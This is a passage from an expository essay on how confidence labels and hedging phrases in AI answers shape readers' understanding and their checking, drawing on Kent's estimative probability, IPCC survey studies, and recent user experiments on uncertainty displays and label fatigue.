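People disagreed about what words for confidence meant long before chatbots. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65–35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

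As a remedy, Kent tied words to ranges, such as 75% "give or take about 12%" for "probable". He first tried eleven grades, but decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and settled on five. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, which is close to the role of UNKNOWN.

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports a survey of members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. The survey collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Participants read eight sentences from the climate panel's reports and estimated the probability each one expressed. In every sample, they placed the probability terms closer to 50% than the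 panel intended.

One group had access to the panel's table of definitions. The other always saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample and language, printing the range brought people's estimates closer to the official meaning, made the terms easier to tell apart and reduced disagreement. For an AI report, this supports writing "HIGH (about 90%)" every time instead of explaining HIGH once in a key. But the survey only tested whether people understood the number. They might still not believe it or act on it.

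Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new numerical ranges for probability terms from how Americans said they used them, then tested the ranges on British and Australian responses. Budescu reports that about 40% of the responses were consistent with the new ranges and 26% with the official ones. Part of the gain came from wider ranges for the extreme terms, and most responses still did not fit.

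The wording of an AI answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different openings and found that people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between the extremes is far too large to be.

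### A model of readers' disagreement

If half of readers take "probably" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 90%, the average of 75% describes neither group. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent a sentence's confidence as a spread of readings. They use a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that depends on two positive numbers, α and β:

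average reading = α / (α + β)

concentration = α + β

A higher concentration means readers agree more closely. For example, α = 14 and β = 6 give an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. With α = 1.4 and β = 0.6, the average is still 70%, but the standard deviation is about 26 points.

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution for the model's original answer, from its wording, its token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers.
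2. Correct the average, using questions with known answers, and leave the concentration unchanged.
3. Search a list of hedging phrases, each with its own distribution, for the closest matches.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those phrases.

Rewriting lowered a version of ECE adapted to distributions by an average of 38% to 59% across five open models and three sets of questions, when the correction came from the same kind of question. The "readers" were three small language models, and each rated every answer three times. Yeh and colleagues checked these raters against human ratings but did not test whether people who read the rewritten answers made better decisions.

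They also propose a measure of how much the truth would surprise readers. It penalizes a phrase less when readers disagree about what it means, so for a wrong answer, an ambiguous phrase scores better than a clear one with the same average reading. This is reasonable for measuring collective surprise, but it makes the measure a poor guide for choosing labels, which should mean the same thing to everyone.

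### Labels that replace checking

Labels can help a reader choose which claims to check, but they can also leave her worse off by leading her to check fewer. The original report had 95 claims, 23 of them false, and its labels were perfectly calibrated. A reader who checked the 35 claims labeled MEDIUM or LOW found 17 of the false ones. If MEDIUM also reassured her and she checked only the ten LOW claims, she would find seven, fewer than the eight or nine she could expect from checking 35 claims at random.

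Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found this kind of effect in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They showed 192 people AI answers to eight medical questions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

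| Display | Agreed with the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words, which was meant to show doubt, significantly increased agreement with the AI. The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it clicked links less often (on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty) and searched the web less often (25%, compared with 34%). No display significantly changed accuracy.

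The fall in searching may be less harmful than it looks. People shown the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. The overall rate in the group shown no uncertainty was also 34%. Most of the searches that people with the diagram skipped would therefore have confirmed a right answer. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail, because the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer. People may have relied on those arguments more than on the scores.

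An explanation from another model can also discourage careful checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people vet AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the answer had support. People worked faster with the retrieved passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. They also worked quickly with the explanations, but they trusted them too much and were less accurate, and long answers appeared to make this worse. A note beside HIGH should therefore link to the supporting passage, since a fluent explanation may reassure readers without helping them check the claim.

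Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. The 26 people in the comparison trusted the model less with this interface than with a plain one, but their measured reliance on the model did not change significantly. Several made few edits under time pressure.

### Too many LOW labels

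Kent warned from experience that a reader "dulled" by many unimportant uses of "possible" might miss the one that called for planning. Too many warnings can also cause a reader who never tires to miss errors. Suppose a cautious agent marks 70 of the 95 claims LOW, including all 23 false ones. A reader who has time to check 35 of those 70 at random can expect to find 11 or 12, about half of the 23 errors, instead of the 17 she found with the original labels.

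The chatbot experiments were too short to test for fatigue. The median session in Kim and colleagues' experiment lasted about 20 minutes, and people in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw only one answer. Someone who uses a labelled coding agent every day might respond to a LOW label in the first week and stop noticing it by the tenth. People were also less willing to use the first-person version, which suggests they might abandon a tool that often expresses doubt.

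The harm from overconfident HIGH labels is better documented than the harm from unnecessary LOW ones. In the medical experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges got 33% of answers right, compared with 65% for people who saw no AI answers. A false claim labeled HIGH may also go unnoticed, while an unnecessary LOW label mainly wastes time. But an agent that lowers its labels to avoid confident errors will produce more LOW labels, some of which may be unnecessary.

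### Designs with and without tests

The table lists designs that researchers have tried with people.

| Design | Effect on readers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number range beside the word | Closer to the intended meaning | Budescu |
| First-person hedge | Less agreement and more right answers, with an AI that was wrong half the time | Kim and colleagues |
| Shorter explanation | Less confidence, no better at spotting errors | Steyvers and colleagues |
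| Shaded words | More agreement, no clear change in accuracy | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| Score for each reasoning step | Fewer searches and clicks, no clear change in accuracy | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| Retrieved passages | Faster checking of comparable quality | *To Believe or Not To Believe* |
| Evidence beside each claim | Less trust, no clear change in reliance | *PaperTrail* |

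Other designs are still proposals. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a confidence score means and what evidence it rests on. For HIGH, the explanation could be as short as "probably right, not checked", which would correct the interviewee who thought the chatbot had verified its answer. Warren and colleagues also suggest highlighting the uncertain part of an answer, but the result for shaded words is a reason to test that carefully first. Budescu proposes letting authors narrow a standard range when the evidence allows it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

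None of the designs in the table was tested against label fatigue. Kent's rule suggests saving warnings for claims that could change a decision. In the report on the lost logins, the unknown number of payment requests deserves a prominent warning because it determines whether the extra database lookup is safe. A doubtful date in the project's history could go in a list at the end. To test this approach, researchers would have to follow people over weeks of ordinary work and record which warnings they still opened.
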